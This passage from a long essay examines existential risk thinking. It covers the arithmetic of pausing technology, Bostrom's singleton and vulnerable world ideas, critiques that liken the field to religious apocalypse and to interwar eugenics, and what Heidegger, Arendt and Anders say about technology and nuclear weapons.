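A permanent halt looks very bad on the same arithmetic. At an extinction risk of 1 in 10,000 per century, humanity could expect to last about a million years on average, although the Earth may stay habitable for a billion. Bostrom's cautious estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives would shrink to about 10¹³. So "progress or perish" is reasonable advice on a scale of millions of years, but it is almost no help to a government deciding what to do this century or in the next ten. Hecker conflates the two timescales when he writes that stalemate would have to count as an existential catastrophe, because only a permanent stalemate would.

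These figures cover only natural hazards. A pause would not remove existing nuclear weapons or the carbon dioxide already in the air. Ord estimates that nuclear war and climate change are each at least as dangerous as all natural hazards combined, so the right-hand column may be the better guide to a pause at today's level of technology. A complete pause would also stop work on defences, though a selective one that let vaccine research continue would preserve some of that work.

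Bostrom made a calculation of his own in 2003 that favours caution even more strongly. From a utilitarian point of view, he argued, lowering existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years in settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, so ten million is a small fraction of the time available. (The trade is less attractive to someone who counts only people now alive, since they would all be dead before the benefits arrived.)

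His sum includes the time lost but not the risk of waiting. At Ord's natural rate, humanity would have roughly a 1 in 22,000 chance of surviving ten million years without better defences. Even a 10,000-year wait adds about one percentage point of natural risk, so a pause that cuts the risk from technology by one percentage point is worth accepting only if it lasts less than roughly 10,000 years. With the higher figure of 1 in 1,000, the limit is about 1,000 years. Either way, the field's own reasoning can justify a pause of many centuries.

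### Inevitability and choice

Bostrom's practical proposal is differential technological development, which is milder than a general pause. It would slow down dangerous technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against nature or other technologies. For instance, it would be better to have good vaccines before anyone can design a virus at home. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute applied the same reasoning to superintelligence, meaning artificial intelligence far more capable than any human. He argued that a friendly superintelligence should come before advanced nanotechnology, since it could help to control nanotechnology but not the reverse.

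The principle fits Bostrom's view of discovery. He says that people can affect when a capability arrives, who develops it and in what context, but not whether it arrives in the long run. A mathematician who solves a famous problem gives the world the solution a little earlier than it would otherwise have had it, and this is worth little if somebody else was about to solve it.

Hecker thinks Bostrom is trying to combine two incompatible views of technology. The American political theorist Langdon Winner described the long-standing conflict between them in his 1970s book *Autonomous Technology*. One view is that technologies are tools, and that people choose every technical change and are responsible for it. The other is that technology develops under its own momentum and people can no longer direct it. Winner's main example of the second view is the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who wrote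 that humans had been reduced to "the level of a catalyst". Bostrom's mathematician resembles Ellul's catalyst, but the point of existential risk research is that people can still take control.

There is no contradiction here, because the end of a process can be fixed while the route is open. Bostrom's example of a traveller illustrates this, though he uses it to make a point about prediction. It may be hard to say where she will be an hour after she sets out, but easy to say that she will have arrived after five hours. Her route can still matter enormously.

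If people can hold a dangerous technology back for five hundred years, they might be able to do so for ever. Bostrom answers that this would be extraordinarily difficult. Enough people would have to want to give up further development. They would have to enforce the decision everywhere, including on underground movements, and keep it in force for tens of thousands of years. They would have to do this without mind control, total surveillance or anything else that would itself transform the human condition.

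Bostrom explains the source of the difficulty more clearly in the shorter essay. When one country adopted policies that stopped growth, he writes, development continued elsewhere, and other countries eventually became strong enough to invade it or force it to reform. The exception he describes is a "singleton", a world order with only one independent agent at the highest level. It would have no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might protect it from revolt.

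So in Bostrom's account technology looks unstoppable mainly because states compete. This is a claim about international politics, and it is very different from Ellul's view. It may well be true, but Bostrom defends it in a couple of sentences. He also says very little about what kind of government a singleton would be. A democratic world federation and a global police state would both fit the definition, and political theorists have studied the differences at length. Hecker's complaint about missing political theory is more convincing here than his complaint about determinism.

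Bostrom later moved further towards prevention. His "vulnerable world hypothesis" concerns the possibility that some future invention will devastate civilisation by default. According to *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, he argues for stronger states, with more global reach and surveillance, to stop such a technology from being invented. His proposal is hard to reconcile with the strict form of the completion conjecture, unless the surveillance state would only delay the invention.

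### What is left for ethics and politics

Ord's idea of the "long reflection" is the best evidence against Hecker's claim that ethics becomes auxiliary. In The Precipice he argues that humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then take time, perhaps centuries, to work out what kind of future would be best before doing anything irreversible. Ethics is the main task of this period, and technology has to wait for it. Given the natural-risk figures above, waiting a few centuries would add little natural risk.

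People in the field have also argued for stopping a technology outright. In 2008 Yudkowsky was thinking about when superintelligence should arrive, but by 2025 he and his colleague Nate Soares were calling for an international halt to attempts to build it.

Hecker could fairly reply that Ord makes a political choice when he puts safety first and leaves the discussion of what humanity is for until later, because the way humanity makes itself safe may settle much of that discussion. A world that had controlled dangerous technology with the surveillance Bostrom describes might not be a good place for centuries of open debate. The long reflection also seems to assume that enough careful thought would bring people towards an answer. Many political theorists doubt this. They think that people will always disagree about how to live and that politics is how they manage to live together anyway, which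 would mean that nobody can postpone politics until humanity is safe.

The arguments for restraint also support Hecker in one respect, because they all appeal to survival as the reason for refusing a technology. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop because superintelligence might kill everyone. Bostrom's surveillance is meant to prevent devastation, and he justifies a ten-million-year delay on the grounds that it makes a vast future more likely. Someone might instead refuse a technology because she thinks that a life of eighty years with ordinary human faculties is a good one, and that her society should preserve it permanently. Bostrom's framework lets her society wait for a very long time. But if it never adopted the technology, he would have to classify the result as permanent stagnation, alongside extinction, even if everyone had chosen it freely and nobody regretted it.

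## Is human extinction a new idea or the old apocalypse in secular form?

When Bostrom counts a contented but unchanging society as an existential catastrophe, he seems to assume that history ought to lead somewhere. Some critics think this assumption comes from religion. They see existential risk research as a retelling of Jewish and Christian eschatology, the doctrine of how history ends and what its end means. In this story, a single event will end human history, the people now alive will decide which way it goes, and something like paradise awaits if they choose well.

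Each part of the apocalyptic story appears in existential risk research. The final event is extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. Hecker notes that Bostrom, Ord, Rees and others think humanity has entered a critical phase, perhaps the most critical in its history. He adds that technological progress "assumes an eschatological quality" once survival depends on it. The paradise is a future of 10⁵² lives, or of people who have overcome their biological limits. A scheme on the Social Science Research Council's website lists the same stages for religious and technological doomsday scenarios: a prophecy, a time of trials, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, and an intervention. In *The Prophet and the Algorithm*, Minakov argues that theological concepts still structure supposedly secular thought. One of his examples is the Silicon Valley researcher who calculates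 the risk from artificial intelligence.

The resemblance between extinction warnings and religious apocalypse doesn't show much by itself, because most serious warnings follow the same pattern. A doctor who tells a patient to quit smoking also describes a fatal outcome, a limited time to act, and a long healthy life as the reward. Critics who say that researchers inherited their story from religion need evidence of where the story came from.

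### History as a salvation story

The best-known attempt to supply that evidence dates from the years around the Second World War, as Jones (2022) describes in *The Hazards of Studying Secular Apocalyptic Thought*. In 1938, the year Nazi Germany invaded Austria, the political philosopher Eric Voegelin published *The Political Religions* in Vienna. He argued that people want perfection and transcendence, and turn to political ideologies when religion weakens. He saw the medieval hope for a perfect empire in Marx and Engels's philosophy of history, Hitler's Third Reich and the Italian fascists' third Rome.

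Karl Löwith's *Meaning in History* (1949) is more relevant here, because he thought that ordinary believers in progress had inherited the religious story too. In a passage McKinnell quotes, he wrote that the ancients "did not presume to make sense of the world". Jews and Christians tried to make sense of it by treating time as a line leading to an ideal end. Modern philosophers of history kept the line and the end but left out God. In Löwith's view, anyone who expects universal history to move towards a better world is still a Jew or a Christian without realising it.

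Judith Shklar, a political theorist, objected in 1965 that communists had never promised anyone eternal salvation. She thought historians of ideas usually get nearer the truth by drawing distinctions than by finding continuities. A year later the German philosopher Hans Blumenberg pointed out that in Christian eschatology God breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress expect the future to grow out of what is already happening. He also thought critics of the modern age used the word "secularisation" to present modern beliefs as religious ones in disguise, which made them look illegitimate before anyone had examined them.

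Blumenberg explained the likeness by replacing Löwith's idea of "transposition" with one of "reoccupation" (Torbidoni 2020, *Secularization, a valid category?*). Christians had answered the question of where history as a whole is going. When people stopped accepting that answer, modern thinkers still felt obliged to answer the question, using ideas of their own.

Jones suggests a strict test, which counts as apocalyptic only those secular thinkers who explicitly mention religious apocalyptic thought and its appeal. Otherwise scholars start to find the apocalypse everywhere, as he thinks the political theorist Alison McQueen did when she saw an allusion to the Book of Revelation in George W. Bush's remark that terrorists might "burrow deeper into caves".

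Existential risk researchers mostly don't meet that test, because their work shows little sign of direct inheritance from religion. Torres discussed religion in a 2015 essay for the IEET, a think tank that Bostrom co-founded, but only to complain that much of humanity was "preoccupied with the wrong apocalypses". Cotton-Barratt and Ord borrowed the word "eucatastrophe" from Tolkien, who also applied it to the birth of Christ, but they took only its fairy-tale sense. Blumenberg's concept of reoccupation fits the field better, since it requires only that researchers are answering an old question.

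### How extinction became thinkable

In *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (2019), the historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan rejects the comparison altogether. He argues that nobody could properly think about human extinction before the Enlightenment, so researchers cannot have inherited the idea from religion. He developed the argument in his book *X-Risk* (2020).

Moynihan thinks apocalypse and extinction are close to opposites. Hear This Idea's *Thomas Moynihan on the History of Existential Risk*, an article accompanying a podcast interview, quotes his summary: "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction anticipates the ending of sense". "Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for unveiling, and in an apocalypse the end of the world reveals a moral order. God brings it about for a reason, judges everyone, and lets conscious life continue in another world. Extinction has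 no divine purpose and no moral lesson, and the rest of the universe carries on with nobody left to find meaning in it.

Before anyone could reach that idea, people had to give up the principle of plenitude, which holds that every genuine possibility eventually happens, so nothing valuable can disappear for good. Aristotle supposed that people had developed each art and science as far as possible, and lost it again, "infinitely often". Astronomers later realised that whole worlds might perish, but people who believed in plenitude could take comfort in the thought that other worlds would be inhabited. Kant was ready to bet everything he owned that at least one of the visible planets had inhabitants. Someone who believes this can imagine the Earth's destruction without thinking that the universe would lose anything irreplaceable.

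Geology undermined plenitude. Medieval scholars had explained fossils as jokes of nature, stones that happened to look like animals. Once naturalists accepted that fossils were traces of living things, they had to explain why so many matched no known species. The English naturalist John Ray suggested that the missing animals were still alive somewhere unexplored. This became harder to believe, and naturalists eventually accepted that species die out. In the late nineteenth century the palaeontologist Louis Dollo added that evolution never returns to an earlier form, so an extinct species would not come back.

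Demography made it easier to see humanity as one large group spread over a planet, with a size that could rise, fall or reach zero. The early statisticians, who called their subject political arithmetic, studied whole populations instead of individuals.

The mathematics of probability allowed people to treat human extinction as a risk. It began with games of chance, where a gambler can count how often a number comes up, but human extinction has no past cases to count. An essay by the minister Thomas Bayes, published in 1763, helped people reason numerically about events with little or no precedent. By the 1770s some were calculating the odds that a comet would hit the Earth, and Byron later wondered whether people might use steam power to hurl mountains at an approaching comet.

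Moynihan adds that these discoveries were not enough, because people also had to stop believing that nature was just and accept that values depend on beings who hold them. He draws on Kant, who held that rational beings give the moral law to themselves. If all such beings died, no morality would remain, at least in this part of the universe. Anyone who accepts any duty therefore has a reason to protect the existence of beings who can have duties. This is why Moynihan counts the idea of extinction as an Enlightenment achievement. Kant described enlightenment as humanity's emergence from immaturity, and in Moynihan's account people grew up when they stopped relying on God or nature to keep them safe.

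He is convincing that the two ideas differ in content, since a medieval Christian who expected the Last Judgement was not expecting extinction. But his argument is less convincing as a reply to Löwith. Under plenitude everything returns, whereas the Last Judgement happens only once. People who thought of history as a single line with an unrepeatable end had part of the idea of extinction before anyone understood fossils.

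Moynihan's own story also goes much as Löwith would expect. In it, humanity moves from error to maturity and makes a discovery it was bound to make. In *X-Risk* he writes that the human vocation "is to liberate itself from its own extinction".

### The eugenicists

That line comes from *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper, 2021), a critical review of *X-Risk* in the Los Angeles Review of Books. Harper mainly objects that the book never uses the word "eugenics", although eugenicists were among the first to treat human survival as a practical problem. He thinks the omission is deliberate. For example, Moynihan describes the eugenics of the biologist J. B. S. Haldane as the "daring task of redirecting our own evolution".

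Harper starts with Darwin, who explained extinction as a routine result of small changes over long periods, whereas earlier naturalists had blamed sudden upheavals. On Darwin's account, people could hope to see extinction coming and plan against it. Darwin's cousin Francis Galton launched the eugenics movement in 1883, and by 1909 the physician Caleb Saleeby was declaring that eugenics would save the world.

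Most of Harper's evidence comes from Britain between the wars. In 1923 Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". Three years later the philosopher Anthony Ludovici wrote that eugenic mating would decide "the survival of human life in a desirable form", and said he would ideally replace birth control with legalised infanticide. In a 1928 lecture, the doctor Charles Bond compared the poor to cancer cells and welcomed the extinction of what he called the degenerate race. In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that without eugenics "Humanity will gradually destroy itself".

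These quotations are not all equally relevant. Haldane was writing about the collapse of civilisation and Bond about "race survival", rather than the extinction of the species. But Bostrom's definition of existential risk also covers more than extinction, and its phrase "desirable future development" is uncomfortably close to Ludovici's. A more direct link, which Harper doesn't mention, is that Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, the possibility that intellectually gifted people will have too few children to sustain an advanced civilisation. He did not think this urgent, partly because he expected genetic engineering to arrive long before natural evolution had much effect.

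Harper doesn't think today's researchers are villains, and he calls Torres hyperbolic for claiming that Bostrom's philosophy has all the ingredients of a genocidal catastrophe. He also notes that Haldane opposed imperialism and Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme. This makes the history more troubling, because people with humane politics and a sincere concern for the species still sorted human beings into those who should reproduce and those who should not. The history doesn't make extinction less likely or less bad, but it shows that the idea of extinction did not pass straight from Enlightenment science to the Future of Humanity Institute.

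### Two kinds of apocalypse

Much of the dispute depends on what "apocalypse" means. Gustafsson Chorell (2024) argues in *Two concepts of apocalypse and apocalyptic history today* (Rethinking History) that people now use the word for two different ideas. In the older one, this world is too corrupt to save and its destruction is inevitable, but believers welcome it because a new world will follow. In secular versions, people still hope for a fresh start but expect it to come from a war or a revolution. In the newer idea, the end of the world means that humans no longer have anywhere to live.

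Other scholars, such as Klaus Vondung, describe the newer idea as the religious story without its happy ending. Gustafsson Chorell disagrees, because people who fear this second kind of end have the opposite attitude to the present. They think the existing world is worth saving, and they demand radical changes to preserve it. His example is the work of climate scientists associated with the Stockholm Resilience Centre, who try to identify the limits within which the Earth stays habitable. They expect many endings in different places and at different times. Gustafsson Chorell does find one old religious motif in their work, the promise, but here living people promise their successors that they will keep the future open.

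Existential risk research contains both ideas. Someone who wants to stop an asteroid so that people can go on living is concerned with human extinction, the newer idea. Bostrom's transhumanist papers are closer to the old idea of apocalypse in one respect, because he hopes that people will leave the present human condition behind and regards its permanent continuation as a disaster. Unlike a religious or revolutionary believer, though, he doesn't want a catastrophe to bring about the change.

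### Who announces the end

A warning can have bad political effects even if it doesn't promise a better world after the catastrophe. *The Apocalypse from Below* (Davidson 2024, American Political Science Review) defines an apocalypse as a vision of the future in which catastrophe destroys familiar institutions and practices. Mid-twentieth-century liberals objected to hopeful visions of this kind because rulers have a reason to hasten the destruction if a perfect society is certain to follow. Many green thinkers object to fearful visions because people who believe collapse is inevitable may give up, and people who believe they can prevent it may accept surveillance or military action that they would otherwise reject.

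Davidson thinks both objections are about an authoritarian reading of history. If history has only one path, whether to liberation or disaster, everybody has to adapt to it, which leaves little room for debate or dissent. Hecker describes a similar narrowing when researchers reason backwards from end states. But researchers who work to lower a risk clearly don't believe history has only one path. In their case, debate narrows because ordinary disagreements about how to live look small beside the possible loss of 10¹⁶ lives.

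Davidson still doesn't want people to stop talking about the end of the world. He compares apocalyptic politics to war, which is always dangerous but sometimes defensible, and borrows the tests that just war theorists apply to a war's cause, conduct and consequences. A movement must have an acceptable goal, which rules out the Nazis, and it must not claim to know the future for certain. His own contribution concerns the cause, by which he means the social position of the people who announce the end.

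Davidson argues that reform offers very little to people whose oppression is part of the normal working of society. Imagining the end of that society helps them understand their position and see that things could be different. In W. E. B. Du Bois's story "The Comet" (1920), a Black man survives the destruction of New York and can finally eat in a smart hotel that had served only white people. But apocalyptic talk by powerful people hides the choices they already have. Davidson's example is the billionaires who say that the only way to survive is to build fortified bunkers or colonies in space.

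Davidson doesn't discuss existential risk research by name, but few of its leading authors would count as oppressed, and some of its donors are billionaires. His test works well on proposed remedies, because it gives us reason to be suspicious when a rich man says that Mars is the only answer. It doesn't help us judge hazards, because the danger an asteroid poses doesn't depend on who discovers it.

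His defence of apocalypse from below also depends on the claim that reforms, including the abolition of slavery and the American civil rights movement, have not fundamentally changed the position of Black people. Readers who think they did will find the defence much weaker.

### Does the likeness matter?

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, a student paper posted on an effective altruism forum, tries to use the religious parallel as evidence. It argues that climate scientists deserve more belief than AI researchers because predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble Christian ones, which are untrustworthy, while predictions about climate change do not. Climate scientists may deserve more belief, but this is a poor reason for it. Gustafsson Chorell finds Noah's flood and the four horsemen in scientists' writing about the climate too, and he doesn't think we can tell from these images what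 the scientists mean. If past prophets were unreliable, it was because of how they reached their predictions, so a useful comparison would be between methods.

*Human Extinction and the Pandemic Imaginary* describes another problem with treating extinction as just one more apocalypse. Scholars can then assume that theologians and historians have already provided the tools for understanding extinction, and dismiss the idea as a relic of the Bible.

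Defenders of the field reply that they attach probabilities to their scenarios. In the table of Ord's estimates that Hear This Idea reproduces, the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years is about 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made dangers. Those three figures alone add up to 1 in 6, his total for all risks. For asteroids and comets, where astronomers have far more evidence, he gives 1 in 1,000,000. The best-supported estimates therefore contribute least to the total. Even so, Ord is not prophesying the end of humanity, since he gives it five chances in six of avoiding catastrophe over that period, and other people can argue that his estimate of the risk is too high.

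Defenders also say that people can avert these catastrophes, which is the point of studying them. This distinguishes them from the catastrophes in the Book of Revelation, but not from every disaster prophesied in the Bible. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that their city would fall in forty days, and God spared it when they repented.

Their last reply is that they promise nothing. This is literally true, since Bostrom never says that a wonderful future will come. But a hope can shape people's priorities without being a promise, and many longtermists rank extinction so far above other disasters mainly because they hope for a vast and good future.

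The religious parallel is more useful for explaining what researchers overlook. If the meaning of a story lies in its ending, the middle matters mainly for what it leads to. People who think about history this way will tend to pay less attention to a disaster that destroys one society but leaves the species intact, and they may regard a society that is happy to stay the same as unfinished. Bostrom defends the second judgement by arguing that transformed humans could have much better lives than ours, and the parallel does not refute that argument. But he and his critics would do well to ask why it seems so natural to speak of human history as one story, with humanity as its only character.

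## What do Heidegger, Arendt and Anders add?

In the 1950s three German philosophers wrote about what nuclear weapons meant for humanity, and all thought that more than survival was at stake. Martin Heidegger, the oldest and most famous, had taught Hannah Arendt and Günther Anders, who met in his seminar and later married, according to Compact's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World*. Arendt and Anders were Jewish and fled Germany in 1933, the year Heidegger joined the Nazi party. Hecker uses all three in the middle of his thesis to argue that existential risk researchers are working on an old problem, and that they overlook what technology does to the people who survive it.

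### Everything as a resource

In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), Heidegger argues that the common view of technology as a collection of tools is correct but misses what is peculiar to modern technology. An old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined the two banks and left the river as it was, whereas a hydroelectric plant makes the river a supplier of water power, so that the Rhine is now "dammed up into the power plant". Heidegger anticipates the objection that the river is still there to look at, and answers that it is there as a stop on a tour arranged by the holiday industry.

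Heidegger used the word *Gestell*, translated as "enframing", for a way of seeing the world in which everything is a stock awaiting further use, or "standing-reserve". An airliner on a runway is one example, since it is there only to be ready for take-off. Heidegger includes people too, mentioning the phrase "human resources" and a clinic's "supply of patients". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Martin Heidegger on Technology* (2025) adds the holiday we take to recharge so that we can be more productive when we get back.

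Heidegger didn't think anyone had chosen to see the world like this. An engineer decides what to build, but not how she sees a river before she starts, just as a medieval monk didn't decide to see nature as God's creation.

Heidegger thought modern technology might kill people, but he worried more that enframing might drive out every other way of seeing, until people regarded themselves as standing-reserve too. Hecker says they would then have lost their humanness. For Heidegger, humanness consists above all in the capacity for "meditative" thinking, which stays open to what things are apart from their use. "Calculative" thinking, by contrast, takes some conditions as given and works out how to get results from them.

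Hecker finds an argument about values here. Calculation has to start from something that wasn't calculated, such as a purpose or a thing worth having for its own sake. Yet people use calculation to turn more and more of what was once given into a matter of choice. If they could eventually change everything, including what they want, they would have no basis for choosing which changes to make. C. S. Lewis made this point in 1943 by asking who exactly will have won if human nature is the last part of nature to surrender to man.

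The argument shows that people can't choose all their values at once, without relying on any they already have, but this doesn't mean they have to leave human nature alone. A smoker who takes a pill to stop craving cigarettes is changing one desire on the basis of others, and could later change those in the same way.

### Existential risk research as "technological behaviour"

Heidegger thought that people who see technology as a neutral tool will respond to its dangers by trying to master it better. If a reactor might explode, they want better controls, then inspectors to check them, then forecasts of what the inspectors might miss. Each new danger brings more of life under technical management. He called this response "technological behaviour".

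Heidegger had already noticed scientists asking how to tame atomic energy before it ran away and destroyed everything. Hecker thinks existential risk researchers are asking the same question about more technologies. Some of them criticise current practice harshly, such as the mathematician Olle Häggström, who compares it to running blindfolded into a minefield. But they want to steer technology better, so Hecker concludes that their work is itself technological behaviour, "a rather old-fashioned response to an old fear".

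Part of his evidence is the field's fondness for the term "dual-use", which describes technologies that can serve good or bad ends. He thinks the term reveals a belief that technology has no values of its own, so human ignorance or malice must be to blame whenever something goes wrong. But he also quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Cambridge centre, who says that such technologies may pose large risks "in and of themselves". Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis doesn't assume that every technology is neutral either. Supporters of differential technological development care which technologies arrive first, and they would have little reason to if they thought all technologies were neutral.

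A bigger problem is that the label of technological behaviour covers far too much. Heidegger applied it even to attempts to understand the present in terms of catastrophe and destruction. By that standard, a pacifist who marches against the bomb because it could kill everyone is behaving as technologically as an engineer who designs a safer one, and so is a parliament that bans it. If almost every response to a danger counts as technological behaviour, the label isn't much of a criticism of existential risk research in particular.

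Heidegger's followers often trace the wish for mastery to utopian hopes, or to what the political theorist George Kateb calls a war with given reality. Hecker concedes that existential risk researchers need not have either motive. Their wish to make the world predictable can come from "the simple, and arguably rather common-sensical, desire for survival". It is much harder to know what to recommend to someone who wants her grandchildren to live than to someone driven by arrogance, who could be advised to be humble.

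### Heidegger's indifference to extinction

Hecker is no less critical of Heidegger. He finds no passage in which Heidegger treats preserving human life as a cause worth fighting for. In the *Memorial Address*, a speech he gave in Messkirch in October 1955 that appears in *Discourse On Thinking*, Heidegger said that even if the hydrogen bombs never went off, "an uncanny change in the world" was coming, compared with which an explosion would mean little.

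One explanation is that Heidegger thought the bomb merely confirmed a destruction that had already happened, since science had long ago stopped treating things as things. In 1949 he called mechanised agriculture "essentially the same" as the manufacture of corpses in gas chambers. Jürgen Habermas called this habit "abstraction by essentialization", because Heidegger looks for the essence behind events and so treats the murder of the Jews as one event among many. Hecker replies that Heidegger may have meant only that both come from the same way of seeing the world, not that they are equally bad. But even on this kinder reading, Heidegger's account doesn't help anyone decide which of them to stop first.

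Heidegger may also have thought that a completely technical world would be worse than no world. Hecker points out that even then he should have opposed both, because dead people cannot recover the meditative thinking he wanted to save.

Or Heidegger may have thought that nothing could be done. He said in Messkirch that no group of statesmen or scientists could "brake or direct" history in the atomic age. He had once put his hopes in Hitler's politics, and in 1948 he told his former student Herbert Marcuse that he had expected National Socialism to bring a spiritual renewal. Later he decided that Nazism had been another form of technological thinking, and that "only a god can save us".

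Hecker calls this deep fatalism, and he is mostly right, but Heidegger wasn't a fatalist about thought. *The Question Concerning Technology* describes the way enframing takes hold of an age as "never a fate that compels". In the same essay Heidegger writes that man "never is transformed into mere standing-reserve", because people do the ordering. In the *Memorial Address*, people are at the mercy of technology only if they give up meditative thinking. But he came close to fatalism about anything a government or a protest movement might do, which infuriated Anders. Anders wrote in his notes that Heidegger was trying to save Being when the real task, in a time of camps and the bomb, was to save actual human beings.

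### Why politics is not engineering

Arendt agreed that technology changes how people live, but she explained the danger by looking at what people do. In *The Human Condition* (1958) she distinguishes making from acting. A carpenter making a table follows a design, stops when the table is finished, and can take it apart if it wobbles. People act when they begin something among others, for instance by giving a speech or calling a strike. Others respond in ways nobody foresaw, and the consequences are never complete. Arendt traced this to plurality, the fact that many people share the earth and no two are alike.

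Arendt thought philosophers since Plato had wanted to replace acting with making. A ruler would design a good society and everyone else would carry out the design, making politics as reliable as carpentry. But this works only if everyone else stops beginning things of their own. She preferred two remedies that leave people free to act. They can forgive one another for what they cannot undo, and they can make promises about a future they cannot predict.

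Arendt worried about modern technology because scientists had begun to "act into nature". Craftsmen had used the materials nature supplied, but nuclear physicists started processes that would never have occurred on earth without them. The unpredictability of human affairs then spreads to nature, where forgiving and promising are useless because a radioactive isotope or an escaped virus cannot keep a treaty as a former enemy can. Hecker gives the example of the climate. Scientists can predict it better than ever, but burning fossil fuels pushes it into states nobody has observed.

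Hecker uses Arendt against Bostrom's idea of technological maturity. He suspects that researchers picture it as a finished house in which humanity can live safely once the dangerous building work is over. He argues that, on Arendt's view, near-complete control over nature would more likely bring near-complete unpredictability, because every new power is another way of starting something. Arendt wrote that no "engineering management of human affairs" would eliminate unpredictability. She thought only "the total abolition of action" might do that, and that even rulers who govern by terror can't be sure of their own future.

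This is wrong as a general law, because some inventions remove more surprises than they create. Vaccination, for example, ended smallpox, which used to strike without warning. But Arendt does give a reason to doubt that technological maturity would be stable if many people held its powers. Bostrom's singleton, with one agent at the top, would avoid this problem if it were a police state, but it would be safe because nobody else could begin anything, which is what Arendt feared. A democratic singleton would leave people room to act, so they could still do things nobody predicted.

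Arendt also thought the bomb had changed what people could sensibly say about politics. In a 1954 essay she discussed the slogan that it is better to be dead than a slave. The slogan appeals to courage, which she thought makes sense because people die anyway and because others will be there to remember what they did. Anyone who uses it to defend risking nuclear war is therefore appealing to courage while accepting that there may be nobody left to remember it. More generally, she thought people had always assumed, when they argued about politics, that the world would outlast them.

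Arendt gives a reason to fear extinction that doesn't involve counting future lives, but she moves too quickly from the possibility that humanity will end to the loss of meaning. Extinction was possible but not certain in 1954, and she had good grounds to expect that her work would have future readers.

### Anders and the things we cannot imagine

Anders thought the American bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 had broken history in two (The Brooklyn Rail, *Welcome to the Anderscene*, 2024), but he could not write about it for years. Political Theology Network's *On the Asynchronicity of Günther Anders* quotes him as saying that his imagination, his thinking, even his "mouth and skin were on strike". The first volume of *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956) contains four essays, on what he called Promethean shame, on radio and television, on *Waiting for Godot*, and on blindness to the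 nuclear threat. The essays, which Against the Current (2026) calls seemingly unrelated, share the idea that people have made things that are too big for them.

Anders used the term "Promethean shame" for the embarrassment people feel when they compare themselves with their own products. Engineers improve machines every year, while the human body has hardly changed in thousands of years and nobody designed it. In Anders's retelling of the Icarus story, the boy is ballast, and the wings could have conquered the skies if they had been able to drop him.

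Hecker sees the same attitude in writing about what Torres calls "agential risk", the risk from people who would end the world if they had the means. Torres argues that dangerous technologies are becoming more powerful and easier to obtain, so even a tiny chance per person adds up. If a million people each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a global catastrophe in a given century, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 63%. With ten million people, it would be over 99.99%.

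Several authors respond by looking for ways to change or control people. Rees has predicted growing pressure to detain potential criminals before they act. Torres discusses drugs or other interventions that might improve people's morals, and the Oxford ethicists Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu write of an "urgent imperative to enhance the moral character of humanity". Hecker calls this an "extortive form of utopianism". Earlier utopians wanted perfect human beings to improve life, but we may now need better human beings just to survive what we have built.

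This observation is disturbing, but it has little to do with shame, because the arithmetic also works for someone who is content with the human body. Instead of starting with the people, the field can try to keep the most dangerous tools out of most hands, for example by regulating the synthesis of viruses. Anders is more useful on the step before the arithmetic, where Torres assumes without argument that the tools will spread.

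Anders is better known for describing a gap between what people can produce and what they can imagine. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Günther Anders, the Philosopher at the End of the World* (2026) opens with the story of Claude Eatherly, an American pilot who flew in support of the Hiroshima mission. His tasks that day were much like those on any other flight, but the mission killed 70,000 people. Eatherly later tried repeatedly to kill himself, and doctors committed him to an institution. Anders corresponded with him and published their letters. Anders thought Eatherly was unusual only because he had tried to feel the size of what he had helped to do.

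Most people don't try, and Anders called this "apocalypse blindness". e-flux's *Unworldliness* recounts a parable in which an evil gnome "cures" a blind man by making him blind to his own blindness. Similarly, Anders's contemporaries knew what hydrogen bombs could do but didn't notice that they couldn't picture it.

### The last age

Anders believed that the age which began in 1945 would be humanity's last, however long it went on, because people would still know how to build nuclear bombs even if governments dismantled them all. In 1972 he collected his atomic essays under the title *Endzeit und Zeitenende* (Dries and Walker, 2023, *Günther Anders' Thesen (nicht nur) zur nuklearen Apokalypse*). *Endzeit*, the end-time, is the period in which humanity can destroy itself, and *Zeitenende*, the end of time, is what happens if it does. He thought the most people could do was make the end-time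 last for ever. Unlike believers in the biblical apocalypse, they could expect nothing after the end, which is why he called another essay *Apocalypse without Kingdom*.

Anders claimed that almost nobody before 1945 had seriously thought about humanity dying out. Moynihan's history shows that this is false, and Anders himself came across an exception. In 1763 Kant considered the possibility that the solar system would perish, and wrote that the loss would not be regrettable because nature would make up for it elsewhere. Anders could not understand how so great a moralist could be so calm. Moynihan's account suggests that Kant was calm because he expected other worlds to be inhabited.

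Brewer (2026), in *Apocalypse-Blindness and Insight*, finds a deeper problem. Anders discovered that an event, the invention of a weapon, could change basic conditions of human life that philosophers usually think events cannot change, such as how people relate to time and history. But he also held that nothing historically new could come after the bomb, which was itself historically new. In Brewer's words, he "both discovers and disavows" the power of events. If one invention could change the basic conditions of life, it is hard to see why another could not change them again. Brewer thinks this limits Anders's politics as well as his philosophy. Anders's position leaves a political movement with little to hope for except further delay.

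Existential risk research supports Brewer's objection. Hecker points out that the bomb is no longer unique, because researchers have identified several other threats on the same scale. And since a natural disaster could have ended human history at any time before Hiroshima, the bomb only made people notice that humanity's survival had never been guaranteed.

### The nuclear realists

The international relations scholars Rens van Munster and Casper Sylvest group Anders with Bertrand Russell, the political scientist John Herz and the historian of technology Lewis Mumford as "nuclear realists". All four thought that nuclear weapons had made ordinary power politics suicidal, and that a realistic person therefore had to demand radical change.

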